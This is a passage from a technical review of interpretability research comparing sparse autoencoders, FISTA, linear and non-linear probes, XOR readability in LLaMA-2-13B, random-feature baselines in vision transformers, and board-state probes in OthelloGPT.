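An SAE could fail because its encoder is too simple or because its dictionary is wrong. To test which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The average correlation between the true features and the best-matching latents hardly changed, staying between about 0.15 and 0.4 for most SAEs. When FISTA used a dictionary learned by the alternating method, the correlation reached 0.75 to 0.95, except when the number of features was large.

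The SAE directions had the right lengths but pointed the wrong way. With 5,000 features, a ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents per input, of which about one was correct. An SAE that keeps only the k largest latents learned more accurate directions when there were few features. With 100 features, its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, but with 5,000, only 3% of the latents it activated were correct. The alternating method also failed with 5,000 features, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.25.

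Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is dictionary learning, not inference. Their swap shows that better inference can't make up for a bad dictionary, but it doesn't show that a simple encoder is good enough with a correct one. O'Neill and colleagues tested that case with 16 features in 8 dimensions. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer matched the true features nearly 10% better than a standard SAE encoder, and optimising the feature activations separately for each input did better still. A better encoder therefore helps, but only a little until the dictionary is roughly right.

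### What happens in real language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on eight text-classification datasets, using activations from two language models. The scores are average test accuracies:

| Model | Linear probe | SAE | FISTA with dictionary learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

On Gemma-2-2B, FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six. This shows that sparse inference is practical with a dictionary of 16,384 directions. But FISTA's lead over the linear probe is less than 0.2 percentage points in both models, and the tests did not hold out any combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural-language benchmark that holds them out. So there is no direct evidence yet that superposition makes linear probes fail on new combinations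 in a real language model.

Vompa's results also suggest that the best inference method depends on the model. He gave SAEs iterative encoders and measured how much a model's loss rose when the SAEs' reconstructions replaced the model's activations. In the language model Qwen3-4B, an encoder that picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution reduced this increase from 0.100 to 0.041. Sixteen rounds of a method that adjusts all latents together raised it to 0.132, although that method helped in CLIP.

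### Telling superposition from non-linear composition

Suppose a linear probe for "red" works on circles and triangles but fails on squares, which were missing from its training data. The network may encode a red square as the sum of "red" and "square", with "square" interfering with the probe's output. Or the encoding may include something beyond that sum.

These explanations predict different results from sparse inference. If the activation is a sum and few enough features are active, FISTA with the correct dictionary should find both "red" and "square". It should need no more latents, and leave no larger residual, than it does for a red circle. A classifier trained on the recovered features of circles and triangles should then work on squares.

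If the network adds a conjunction direction for "red square", the sum of the "red" and "square" directions does not include that component. The residual will be larger, or FISTA will use unrelated latents to reconstruct the missing component. The number of active latents is worth checking as well as the residual, because a large dictionary can reconstruct almost anything with enough active latents.

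The probe's label should be a single feature. If the label is the XOR of two bits, a linear probe will fail even on perfectly recovered features, because XOR is not linearly separable in those bits. Sparse inference also cannot recover binding from a plain sum of features, because the sum does not record which features belong together.

Linear measures can cause a similar error in comparisons between networks. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu and Issa (2026) found that two networks with identical features can look less alike on these measures than two that share only some features. Comparing latents obtained through sparse recovery, instead of raw activations, corrected the error.

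If sparse inference recovers features in new combinations, that is good evidence that the features are encoded linearly. A failure is ambiguous, because nobody knows the correct dictionary of a real model and the learned one may be wrong. Both ways of learning a dictionary failed with 5,000 features, even though the encoding was linear. A learned dictionary may also have a latent for a common pair of features, which would not help with a new pair. Researchers should therefore first check whether sparse inference recovers the labelled features in familiar combinations. If it does not, its failure on new combinations is not evidence of non-linear composition.

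## Why a linear probe can succeed on combinations the network does not use

A linear probe can also mislead by detecting a combination that the network has no apparent use for. In January 2024, Sam Marks found that linear probes on the language model LLaMA-2-13B could detect the XOR of two unrelated properties of a text almost perfectly. Two later papers, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) and *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025), offer explanations of how such XORs could arise.

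### XORs in LLaMA-2-13B

The finding grew out of a puzzling result in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), which tested contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a model's knowledge without labels. The method takes two versions of each question, one answered "true" and one answered "false", and trains a linear probe to give them opposite outputs. Farquhar and colleagues added "banana" to both versions of half the questions and "shed" to both versions of the rest. The method sometimes sorted the questions by these words instead of by their correct answers.

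A probe that only detected "banana" would give both versions of a question the same output, which the method penalises. The probe therefore had to compute "ends in banana" XOR "answered false". This is 1 for the "true" version of a banana question and 0 for the "false" version, and the reverse for a shed question.

Marks doubted that a linear probe could read a XOR b. Rohin Shah, who worked on the experiment, replied that the model might give the XOR its own direction. If the model has directions for a, b and a XOR b, every yes-or-no function of the two bits is linearly readable, which could help later layers. Shah thought the pattern might be common but did not claim that it held for all features. Marks found even this weaker claim implausible and ran an experiment to disprove it.

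The texts were 1,500 statements about cities, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and 1,500 negated ones, such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States". Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Marks took the layer 14 activation at the final full stop and trained linear probes on 80% of the texts. The probe for "begins with Alice" XOR "contains not" was almost perfect on the other 20%, whereas a probe that computed OR instead would have been right only 75% of the time. There is no obvious reason for the model to compute this XOR.

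Several variations bear on what the probe was reading:

- Marks subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each of them, and did the same for the others. Linear probes could then no longer detect "not", but they could still read the XOR.
- XOR probes also worked when the name came at the end, and on random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".
- Marks shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the overall statistics. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", but their accuracy on the XOR did not exceed 75%.

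The last result suggests that the XOR in LLaMA depends on training, but it may not appear in every model. In a preliminary test on product reviews with a different model, another researcher read both bits with over 90% accuracy but the XOR with at most 75%. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, XOR probes beat 75% only in the last layer, at step 16,000 of training.

### Why Marks expected the opposite

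If models stored XORs as prominently as the features themselves, linear probes should fail whenever some unrelated property changes between training and testing. Suppose the activation is

h = a·u + b·v + (a XOR b)·t

where u, v and t are perpendicular, u has length one and t has length r. A researcher trains a probe for a on texts in which b is always 0. On these texts a XOR b equals a, so the probe can't distinguish the two and puts weight on both directions. Its weights are proportional to u + t, and its score is

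a + r²(a XOR b)

In training, the probe's score is 0 when a is 0 and 1 + r² when a is 1, so the threshold is halfway between them, at (1 + r²)/2. If b is 1 in the test texts, the score is r² when a is 0 and 1 when a is 1. When r is 1, these two scores are equal, so the probe cannot distinguish the two values of a.

In practice, probes often keep working after such changes. Marks's own probe for whether a statement is true was trained only on "Alice:" statements but also worked on "Bob:" statements. Transfer from plain to negated statements was worse.

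The formula suggests this is possible because, for any r below 1, the two test scores still fall on opposite sides of the threshold. With r = 0.3, the gap shrinks only from 1.09 to 0.91. The XOR direction in LLaMA seems to be weak. When Marks looked at the principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance in order, "not" appeared on the first and "Alice" on the third, but their XOR became visible only after the fifth. A weak XOR direction still reduces the probe's margin for error, and researchers can't easily balance their training data against every property a model might combine with the one they are probing.

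Marks's second objection was that a model would not have the capacity to represent every XOR, since n bits have about 2ⁿ of them, counting those of three or more bits. A theorem of Forster's implies that if all combinations of the n bits occur, making every XOR linearly separable takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so at most 24 bits could have all their XORs linearly readable at once. XORs of pairs require far fewer dimensions, and Marks tested only those.

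### Useful computation or by-product

Researchers who discussed the result proposed two kinds of explanation, and both could be partly right. The first is that the XOR is useful. For example, the XOR of whether a sentence contains "not" and whether the underlying claim is true gives the truth of the sentence. A model might routinely compute XORs with "not" and then use only some of them. It might also compute many combinations in its early layers because it hasn't yet determined which ones it will need.

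The second explanation is that the XOR is a by-product of other computation. The model may represent "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is also present, perhaps because the two features compete for the same attention heads. If the change is a consistent vector, it acts as a conjunction direction for "Alice and not", which lets a linear probe read the XOR even if no later layer uses that direction. Marks gave the most weight to another version, in which the probe adds up faint signals from many useful features that happen to correlate with "Alice and not". The probe's near-perfect accuracy is hard to explain this way, because it would require either very many such features or a few with very little noise.

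The low variance of the XOR direction fits the by-product explanation better, but a model might also represent a useful combination with low variance if it rarely needs it. The probe's accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations. Work on artificial networks has since shown that such by-products are easy to produce.

### Computing every AND at once

Hänni and colleagues studied how many ANDs a single layer can compute. Their task, Universal-AND, starts from m bits, of which at most s are 1 on any input. The layer must make the AND of every pair linearly readable, with an error below ε on every allowed input. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron:

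ReLU(a + b − 1)

The AND of two bits is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. A set of m = 1,000 bits has 499,500 pairs, so computing the AND of every pair with one neuron per pair takes 499,500 neurons.

Their construction shares the neurons among the pairs:

1. Connect each neuron to a small random subset of the bits, with weight 1 and a bias of −1. The neuron is then active only if at least two bits in its subset are 1.
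2. To read a AND b, average all the neurons connected to both a and b.
3. If both bits are 1, every neuron in this average is active. If only one is 1, a neuron in the average is active only if it also happens to be connected to another active bit, which is rare when s is small.

For very large m, the number of neurons needed grows as 1/ε² times a power of log m, much more slowly than the number of pairs. If we set the unknown constants in the proof to one and ε to 0.5, the construction needs fewer neurons than the obvious solution only when there are more than about 33,000 bits.

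They also prove that a layer with random weights can do the same, at the same rate of growth, which is more relevant to probes. To read a AND b, a linear readout adds the activations of neurons whose weights for a and b have the same sign and subtracts the activations of those whose weights have opposite signs. When both bits are 1, same-sign weights reinforce each other and opposite-sign weights partly cancel. If the weights have a standard deviation of one and no other bits are active, the same-sign neurons average 0.80 and the opposite-sign neurons 0.33. When only one bit is 1, both groups average 0.40, so the difference is zero.

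If a, b and their AND are linearly readable, so is their XOR, which equals a + b − 2ab, where ab is the AND. An untrained layer can therefore contain a readable XOR for every pair of its inputs. Hänni and colleagues suggest this could explain Marks's finding, and they warn that a network may not use everything a probe or an SAE finds in it.

The explanation must account for Marks's shuffled model, in which probes could not read the XOR with more than 75% accuracy. The theorem guarantees a small error only when the layer is wide enough and few bits are active, and shuffling may have left the two bits too weakly represented at the final token. Training could also help by making many copies of each bit, since random layers seem to produce readable XORs more easily when their inputs are redundant. The theorem shows that such by-products are possible, but it does not show that Marks found one.

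Combinations that a network computes for its own use face tighter limits. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a layer with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features in superposition. For 5,120 neurons, with the constant set to one, that is about 3 million. They prove this by counting the bits needed to specify which pairs the network combines. In a random layer, the analyst supplies this specification by choosing the readout weights afterwards, so combinations that arise as by-products don't use up the network's capacity in the same way.

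### Why a probe still prefers the basic feature

Newgas trained small networks on Universal-AND, typically with 100 bits, 3 of them active, and 1,000 neurons. The trained networks connected every neuron to every bit, unlike the sparse construction. Each neuron used two weights, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the bits and −0.25 for the rest.

For any two bits a and b, the neurons then fall into four classes. The table gives each class's average output for a bias of 0.05, ignoring the other bits.

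| a | b | A: 0.1 for both | B₁: 0.1 for a, −0.25 for b | B₂: −0.25 for a, 0.1 for b | C: −0.25 for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four columns are linearly independent, so some weighted sum of them gives any function of a and b:

- a AND b = 4A − 4B₁ − 4B₂ + 4C
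- a = 4A + (8/3)B₁ − 4B₂ − (8/3)C
- a XOR b = (20/3)B₁ + (20/3)B₂ − (40/3)C

The network had learned only AND, but XOR could also be read out linearly. The same pattern of readouts appeared when Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. When about 10 or more of every 100 bits were active, the networks began to learn cruder solutions.

A probe needs larger weights to read XOR than to read *a*. The weights on class C neurons must be especially large, because reading XOR depends heavily on that class and it contains only about one neuron in 16. The sum of the squared weights over all neurons is 12.5 times as large for XOR as for *a*. Most researchers train probes with a penalty on squared weights, so a probe that could use either would rely more on *a*. Newgas notes that a penalty on absolute weights can reverse this.

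This helps explain why XORs can be readable without ruining other probes. With the smallest weights that separate a = 0 from a = 1 when b is always 0, the gap between the two scores shrinks by only 13% when b changes to 1. However, b also raises both scores, leaving the score for a = 0 just below the old threshold, where a little interference would cause errors. A probe that seems to fail under new conditions may therefore only need a new threshold, which is worth checking before concluding that its direction is wrong.

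### Random features make almost any smooth target readable

XOR is one case of a more general problem. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) considers an input generated from k underlying factors z, such as the positions of objects in a picture, and a network that turns the input into an activation f with d coordinates. The paper shows that if each coordinate is a random nonlinear function of the input, a linear probe can recover the factors to any desired accuracy, provided d is large enough.

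The argument treats each factor as an average over infinitely many random functions, each with its own weight. A random sample of d functions gives an approximate average, and the expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/d. To keep the error below e with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

d ≥ kK²R²/(eδ)

Here K bounds the size of each random function, and R measures how complicated the factors are for this family of functions. Smooth factors have a small R and need fewer coordinates. The network doesn't have to learn anything about the factors.

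The usual score for such a probe is forward R², the share of the factors' variance that it explains. Two very different representations can give a forward R² near 1. In what Kutluozen and colleagues call a linear world model, the activation is mostly a weighted sum of the factors. In what they call a kernel machine, the probe can still recover the factors, but they account for little of the activation's variance, and the rest is nonlinear structure that the probe does not use.

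### Three further measurements

They propose three ways to tell these representations apart. The first, reverse predictivity, runs the regression backwards, from the factors to the activation:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − (Wz + μ)‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²

W and μ are the best-fitting matrix and constant, and E is an average over inputs. If an activation contains k factors in separate coordinates of variance one, plus M unrelated coordinates of the same variance, a linear map from the activation predicts the factors perfectly (forward R² is 1), but a linear map from the factors explains only k/(k + M) of the activation's variance (R²_rev). With two factors and 1,000 other coordinates, R²_rev is about 0.2%.

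Even a perfect linear code for r independent factors can't explain more variance than the activation's r largest principal components contain. This gives a ceiling:

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r)/(λ₁ + … + λ_d)

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th component. Kutluozen and colleagues report R²_rev/C_r beside the raw value to make networks comparable.

The second measurement, spectral concentration, shows whether the leading components represent the factors. It is the share of a component's variance that is linear in the factors, averaged over the first r components. Unlike R²_rev, it weights those components equally.

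The third is transfer to new conditions. A researcher trains the probe on one kind of input and tests it on another with the same factors, such as the same scenes drawn in a different style.

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried these measurements on a simulation with two factors. They passed the factors through 256 random cosine functions and then through a small ReLU network, which they either left at its random starting weights or trained to report the factors. For transfer, they trained the probe near the centre of the factors' range and tested it further out. With 1,024 neurons, the results were:

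| Network | Forward R² | R²_rev | Spectral concentration | R² outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Forward R² had already reached about 1 for the random network with around 100 neurons. Only reverse predictivity clearly separates all three networks. Weight decay penalises large weights, and reading a factor from a low-variance direction takes large weights. Training with weight decay therefore pushes the factors into high-variance directions, even though the network outputs them equally well without it.

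In the random network, the first two components hold only 25% of the variance, so an R²_rev of 0.2 is about four fifths of its ceiling. Reporting only that ratio would make the random network look much like a linear world model.

### Six vision transformers and their random twins

For a test on real networks, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 underwater scenes and 10,000 Wild West scenes. Each scene has four people and two animals, and the 12 factors are their positions. They compared six trained vision transformers, including versions of DINOv3 and CLIP, with copies that had random weights. The table gives the range across the six.

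| | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.86–0.91 | 0.45–0.74 |
| R²_rev | 0.17–0.26 | 0.02–0.03 |
| R²_rev as a share of the ceiling | 0.26–0.38 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.21–0.27 | 0.02–0.04 |
| Correlation after a change of style | 0.26–0.48 | 0.02–0.31 |

Training clearly adds something that random features lack, and reverse predictivity shows this better than the probe's accuracy does. But the trained networks are far from linear world models, because the positions account for at most about a quarter of their variance. The largest DINOv3 model gave more accurate readings than the smallest, but the positions accounted for less of its variance. This is not necessarily a defect, since a general-purpose network has many other things to represent.

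The random copies matter as much as the new measurements because they show how well a probe can do on a network that has learned nothing. A random copy of ResNet-50, an older kind of vision network, reached a forward R² of 0.95 on these scenes, compared with 0.93 for the trained network. Without this comparison, an analyst might have credited training with the entire 0.93.

A random-network baseline is easy to get wrong. Kutluozen and colleagues first used the same penalty on probe weights for trained and random networks, and the random copy of one DINOv3 model reached a forward R² of 0.33. When they chose the penalty separately for each network, the random copy reached 0.66. Its activations had much less variance, so the probe needed larger weights to read them, and the fixed penalty had kept those weights too small.

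A high reverse score doesn't prove that a network has learned anything, either. On dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes on a black background, the random copy of the same DINOv3 model had an R²_rev of 0.61, while the trained model had 0.09. A random network that stays close to its input can score well when position and size already explain much of the image. For two of the six combinations of transformer and benchmark dataset, whether the trained or the random network scored higher depended on how the researchers encoded the factors as numbers.

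They also used pictures of two cartoon faces, which test binding more directly. The probe had to predict the features of the left face and the right face separately. Forward R² stayed below about 0.45 for every feature, even in the trained network. With one face, it had been far higher for most features. The random copy did as well as the trained network on position, size and skin colour. The labels may be part of the difficulty, since deciding which face is on the left requires comparing two positions.

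### A faithful curved code also scores low

Kutluozen and colleagues note that their measures, reverse predictivity (R²_rev) and spectral concentration, are both linear, so a network that stores a factor faithfully along a curve will score low on them. Suppose a network represents hue, an angle θ between 0 and 2π, as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. This preserves all the information about hue, but R²_rev is only 0.30 if the factor list contains θ itself, compared with 1 if it contains cos θ and sin θ instead.

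Combinations of features raise the same problem. Let a and b be independent bits written as −1 and 1, so that their product ab carries the same information as their XOR, and let the activation hold a, b and ab in three coordinates of equal variance. With only a and b in the factor list, R²_rev is 2/3 because the variance from ab is unexplained. Adding ab to the list raises R²_rev to 1. A low score can therefore mean that the analyst left a combination out of the list, and the increase from adding that combination measures its share of the variance. If the ab coordinate were only 0.3 times as large as the other two, as in the earlier example of a weak XOR direction, the increase would be about 4 percentage points.

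A network may still use a combination that accounts for only a small share of the variance, because rare or superposed features can be stored in low-variance directions. Kutluozen and colleagues note that their variance-based measurements underweight such features. Testing whether the network uses an XOR that a probe can read requires changing the XOR in the activation and checking whether the output changes.

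## The board state in OthelloGPT, judged non-linear, then linear, then factored

Probes could read an XOR in LLaMA-2-13B that the model had no apparent use for. In OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on a board game, linear probes failed to read the board state even though the model tracks and uses it, because the researchers' label was an XOR of two things the model stores. A second analysis changed the label and found linear directions for the board, and a later paper argued that these directions share a further structure. All three analyses concern the same trained model, so their different conclusions come from the choice of labels and probes.

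### A board that linear probes could not read

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must enclose a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the enclosed discs change colour. One move can therefore change squares far away, and a disc can change colour many times. A player with no legal move passes.

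Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer with 512-dimensional activations on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves and learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions. A second model was trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. When tested on the full range of games, its top prediction was illegal in 0.02% of positions, so memorised games can't explain the low error rate.

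They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates across the layers:

| Probe | Trained model | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Non-linear, one hidden layer | 1.7% | 25.4% |

To test whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations by gradient descent until the non-linear probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. They concluded that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

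The random-weights column shows that the non-linear probe doesn't work out the board from the list of moves by itself. If it could, it would also have succeeded on the random network. But the probe might instead combine two features that only the trained model has computed, and comparing it with a random network can't rule that out.

The linear probe's error rates suggest that it detected empty squares but often got the colour of discs wrong. Always answering "empty" is wrong 53% of the time, so 53% of the squares hold a disc. A probe that detects every empty square and guesses the colour of every disc would be wrong on half of those, or 26.5% of all squares. The error on the random network is almost exactly that. If the probe on the trained model also detected every empty square, it got the colour right for just over 60% of the discs.

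### Mine or yours

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda started from individual neurons. One neuron in layer 5 responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when black was to move, and to the opposite colours when white was. In both cases, the player to move had the disc on E2 and the opponent had the one on D1.

Nanda then trained one linear probe on positions with black to move and another on positions with white to move. Both were almost perfect, and their directions were nearly the negatives of each other. A single linear probe has to use one direction for all positions, so improving it on black's turns makes it worse on white's.

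Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore changed the labels. A disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent. The table gives the accuracy at each probe's best layer:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
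| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

For a square with a disc on it, let the new label y be 1 if the disc is "yours" and 0 if it is "mine", and let the turn q be 1 if white is to move and 0 if black is. The old label is then y XOR q.

| To move | q | Disc | y | Colour | y XOR q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | mine | 0 | black | 0 |
| Black | 0 | yours | 1 | white | 1 |
| White | 1 | mine | 0 | white | 1 |
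| White | 1 | yours | 1 | black | 0 |

"White" is y XOR q, and "black" is its negation, so no linear probe can read the colour from separate directions for y and q. Nanda speculated that the earlier non-linear probe had learned to compute colour from y and q. This fits the figures, because a linear probe that detects empty squares and guesses colours would score about 73%.

The explanation also requires the model to represent whose turn it is. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a new copy of the model on 5 million games, and a linear probe predicted the turn with over 99% accuracy. Players sometimes pass, so the turn doesn't depend only on whether the number of moves is odd or even. When Baldwin added the direction for "black to play" in an early layer, the board readings did not change at first, but over the next few layers the model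 rebuilt its board to match the new turn, with some mistakes. The turn therefore seems to be a separate feature that the model uses to compute the board.

If the model had stored colour and turn instead, "mine" would have been the XOR of the two. Labelling discs relative to the current player suits the task better, because the legal moves stay the same if every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player. Nanda and colleagues also found some attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's.

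The new directions can also be used to control the model. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added one vector to the activation at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method. When they removed a disc, the new directions left 0.02 errors and the gradient method left 0.11. Without any edit, there were about 2.7 errors per position.

Nanda reports that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted beforehand that the non-linear probe was computing something from a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both papers, had expected a truly non-linear representation.

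### Reading the board or the list of moves

A probe might score well by detecting who placed each disc, without detecting which discs have changed colour since. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well this would work on the original OthelloGPT. A classifier that was given who placed each disc and how long ago, but nothing about colour changes, reached 80% accuracy on black, white and empty, and 81% on the relative labels.

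Linear probes on the model's activations scored 74.5% for black-or-white labels and 98.6% for mine-or-yours labels. The first result thus gives no evidence that the model tracks changes of colour, while the second gives strong evidence. Garg also trained linear probes on the placement record and the activation together. Adding the activation to the record changed accuracy by −0.1 percentage points for black-or-white labels and +18 for mine-or-yours labels. The activation contained the colours, but no linear probe could use them to predict black or white, so conditional probing doesn't protect against a bad label.

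The old labels also made the task harder for a non-linear probe. With only about 4,700 training positions per square, it reached 89.2% on black, white and empty, well below the linear probe's score on the relative labels. So when a non-linear probe beats a linear one, researchers should consider looking for a variable that applies to the whole input, such as whose turn it is, and training a separate linear probe for each of its values. If these probes succeed and their directions are nearly opposite, the label is probably an XOR.

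*MetaOthello* (2026) found that linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" also work on models trained with other versions of the rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looked for a second linear copy of the board. For each square, it removed the two directions that a 99.4% accurate probe used to separate the three labels, then trained a new probe. The new probe scored 33%, which is chance level for three labels. This suggests that there is no second linear copy, but the score is surprisingly low, because always answering "empty" would score about 47% on ordinary positions.

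### Separate vectors for squares and labels

A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, one for each pair of a square and a label. Nothing in this list indicates that "mine on A1" and "mine on A2" have a label in common, or that "mine on A1" and "empty on A1" have a square in common. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg tested whether these directions can be built from shared parts. Their probe treats squares as roles and labels as fillers, as in a tensor product representation. It learns:

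- a role vector r for each of the 64 squares
- a filler vector f for each of the three labels
- a linear map M that turns the activation h into a binding matrix B = M(h)

The score for a square and a label is

r′Bf

where r′ is r written as a row. For each square, the probe chooses the label with the highest score. Like the shared matrices for colours and shapes in vision probes, this forces different combinations to reuse the same parts.

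With 52 dimensions for roles and 2 for fillers, the probe was 99% accurate at layer 7, as good as the linear probes. It has 64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582 parameters, whereas the linear probes have 192 × 512 = 98,304. Multiplying out r, f and M gives one direction in activation space for each square and label. With 56 role dimensions, these directions were very similar to those of separately trained linear probes. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg conclude that linear directions may be projections of a more structured representation, but they do not claim that the model uses tensor products.

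### A linear score and a fairer count

The new probe contains products, but they are products of its own weights. Once training has fixed r, f and M, the score for a given square and label is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates:

r′M(h)f = w·h

It therefore can't detect anything that a linear probe would miss, unlike the quadratic probes for binding in images. The finding concerns structure that the linear directions share.

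The parameter comparison also overstates the reduction. The probabilities for a square depend only on the differences between its three scores, so two directions per square are enough, for example one for "mine rather than yours" and one for "empty rather than yours". The board then takes 64 × 2 = 128 directions, or 65,536 parameters. The 52-dimensional probe has 14% fewer parameters than this, not 42% fewer.

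With 64 role dimensions and 2 filler dimensions, B has 128 entries, so each square can have two entries to itself. The probe can then express any set of linear probes, including probes for a network with no shared structure. Its directions match those of the linear probes almost perfectly, as expected, because the two are the same classifier written in different ways. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg explain this and use a smaller probe for their later tests.

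They also built a version that splits each square into a row and a column, with 8 dimensions for each and 2 for the label. This version is also full size, since 8 × 8 × 2 = 128. It has 65,670 parameters, slightly more than the linear probes need.

The probe would need at least two filler dimensions for any network, so this requirement is not evidence about OthelloGPT. With one dimension, the three filler vectors would be three numbers, and the middle number could never give the highest score.

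### What the smaller probe adds

With fewer than 64 role dimensions, the probe does make a claim about the directions. If there are 52 role dimensions and 2 filler dimensions, the two directions for a square s are

- mine rather than yours: r₁n₁ + r₂n₂ + … + r₅₂n₅₂
- empty rather than yours: r₁k₁ + r₂k₂ + … + r₅₂k₅₂

Here r₁ to r₅₂ are the entries of the square's role vector, and all squares share the vectors n and k. The same 52 numbers must work for both directions. Evidence for this restriction comes from compression, geometry and interventions.

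As a compression baseline for their tensor product probe, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg used truncated singular value decomposition, a standard method that approximates the 192 linear directions by combinations of k shared ones. With k = 80, it has about as many parameters as their probe but was only 85% accurate. Reaching 99% took k = 120 and about 50% more parameters than their probe. However, they applied this method to probes that had already been trained, while the tensor product probe was trained with its restriction from the start. A linear probe trained with 80 shared directions would be a fairer comparison.

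A baseline in the same paper is a bigger problem for the argument from compression. It gives each square-label pair its own random vector and represents each board as the sum of 64 such vectors. These vectors have no shared structure, yet a tensor product probe trained on the sums also reached 99% accuracy. High accuracy with a compressed probe is therefore weak evidence that OthelloGPT's directions share parts.

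The geometry of the role vectors is better evidence. For each square with n neighbours on the board, the researchers took the n most similar role vectors, and about 60% of these belonged to true neighbours. The distance between two squares, counted in rows and columns, explained 54% of the variance in the similarity of their role vectors, compared with 24% for the random code and 3% for a further baseline with randomly coloured boards. The statistics of real games evidently produce some of the geometry, but OthelloGPT's activations seem to add to it.

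The similarities between role vectors depend on which of many equivalent solutions the training finds, because one can stretch all the vectors and compensate in M without changing any score. Repeating the training with different starting weights and penalties would show how stable the similarities are. Also, neighbouring squares could have similar "mine" directions even if the "empty" directions followed a different pattern. Baldwin found, for example, that changing the disc on A1 also changed the one on B2, because their directions overlap. The overlap could reflect the model's own representation or a correlation in the games that the probe had picked up.

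To intervene on the model, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg replaced one square's filler in the binding matrix and converted the change back into a vector in activation space. Adding this vector at every layer left almost no errors in the predicted moves, even when they edited several squares at once. But edits with the ordinary linear directions worked just as well. They also tried all combinations of ten strengths for every test position, which makes a low error easier to reach with either probe. The interventions confirm that the directions affect the model's moves, but not that squares and labels are separate parts of the representation.

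### A control with shuffled squares

A better test would break the link between a square's two directions. Renaming the squares consistently would not do this, because each role vector is free and would simply move with its name. The control has to mismatch the squares between the two directions:

1. Replace the three labels with two yes-or-no questions, "is this square empty?" and, where there is a disc, "is it mine?"
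2. In the real version, use the same role vector for both questions about a square. In the shuffled version, use it for the first question about that square and the second question about another square, with the pairs fixed at random.
3. Train both versions with 64 role dimensions, then with fewer and fewer, and compare their accuracy on new games.

The comparison should leave out the four centre squares because they are never empty. With 64 dimensions, both versions can express any linear probe and should do equally well. If the two directions for a square share a component, the shuffled version should lose accuracy sooner as the number of dimensions falls. The statistics of the game could also cause a gap between the versions, so the same comparison on the random code would provide a baseline.

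An even stricter test would leave out the second question for a few squares during training. The probe would then learn those squares' role vectors only from the question about emptiness, and would have to predict their "mine" directions. This would work only with far fewer role dimensions than squares, since otherwise the other squares would barely constrain the prediction.

The same control would be useful for language models. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* fitted tensor products to activations for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations as possible subjects and objects. The fit explained over 90% of the variance in models built to represent sentences and over 60% in general language models. Linear probes built from the fit performed about as well as trained ones. But if the filler vectors have enough dimensions, a tensor product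 can give "chef" as subject and "chef" as object two unrelated directions. Shuffling the occupations in the object role alone, and refitting with fewer and fewer filler dimensions, would show whether the two directions are related.

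## What sparse autoencoders do with combined features

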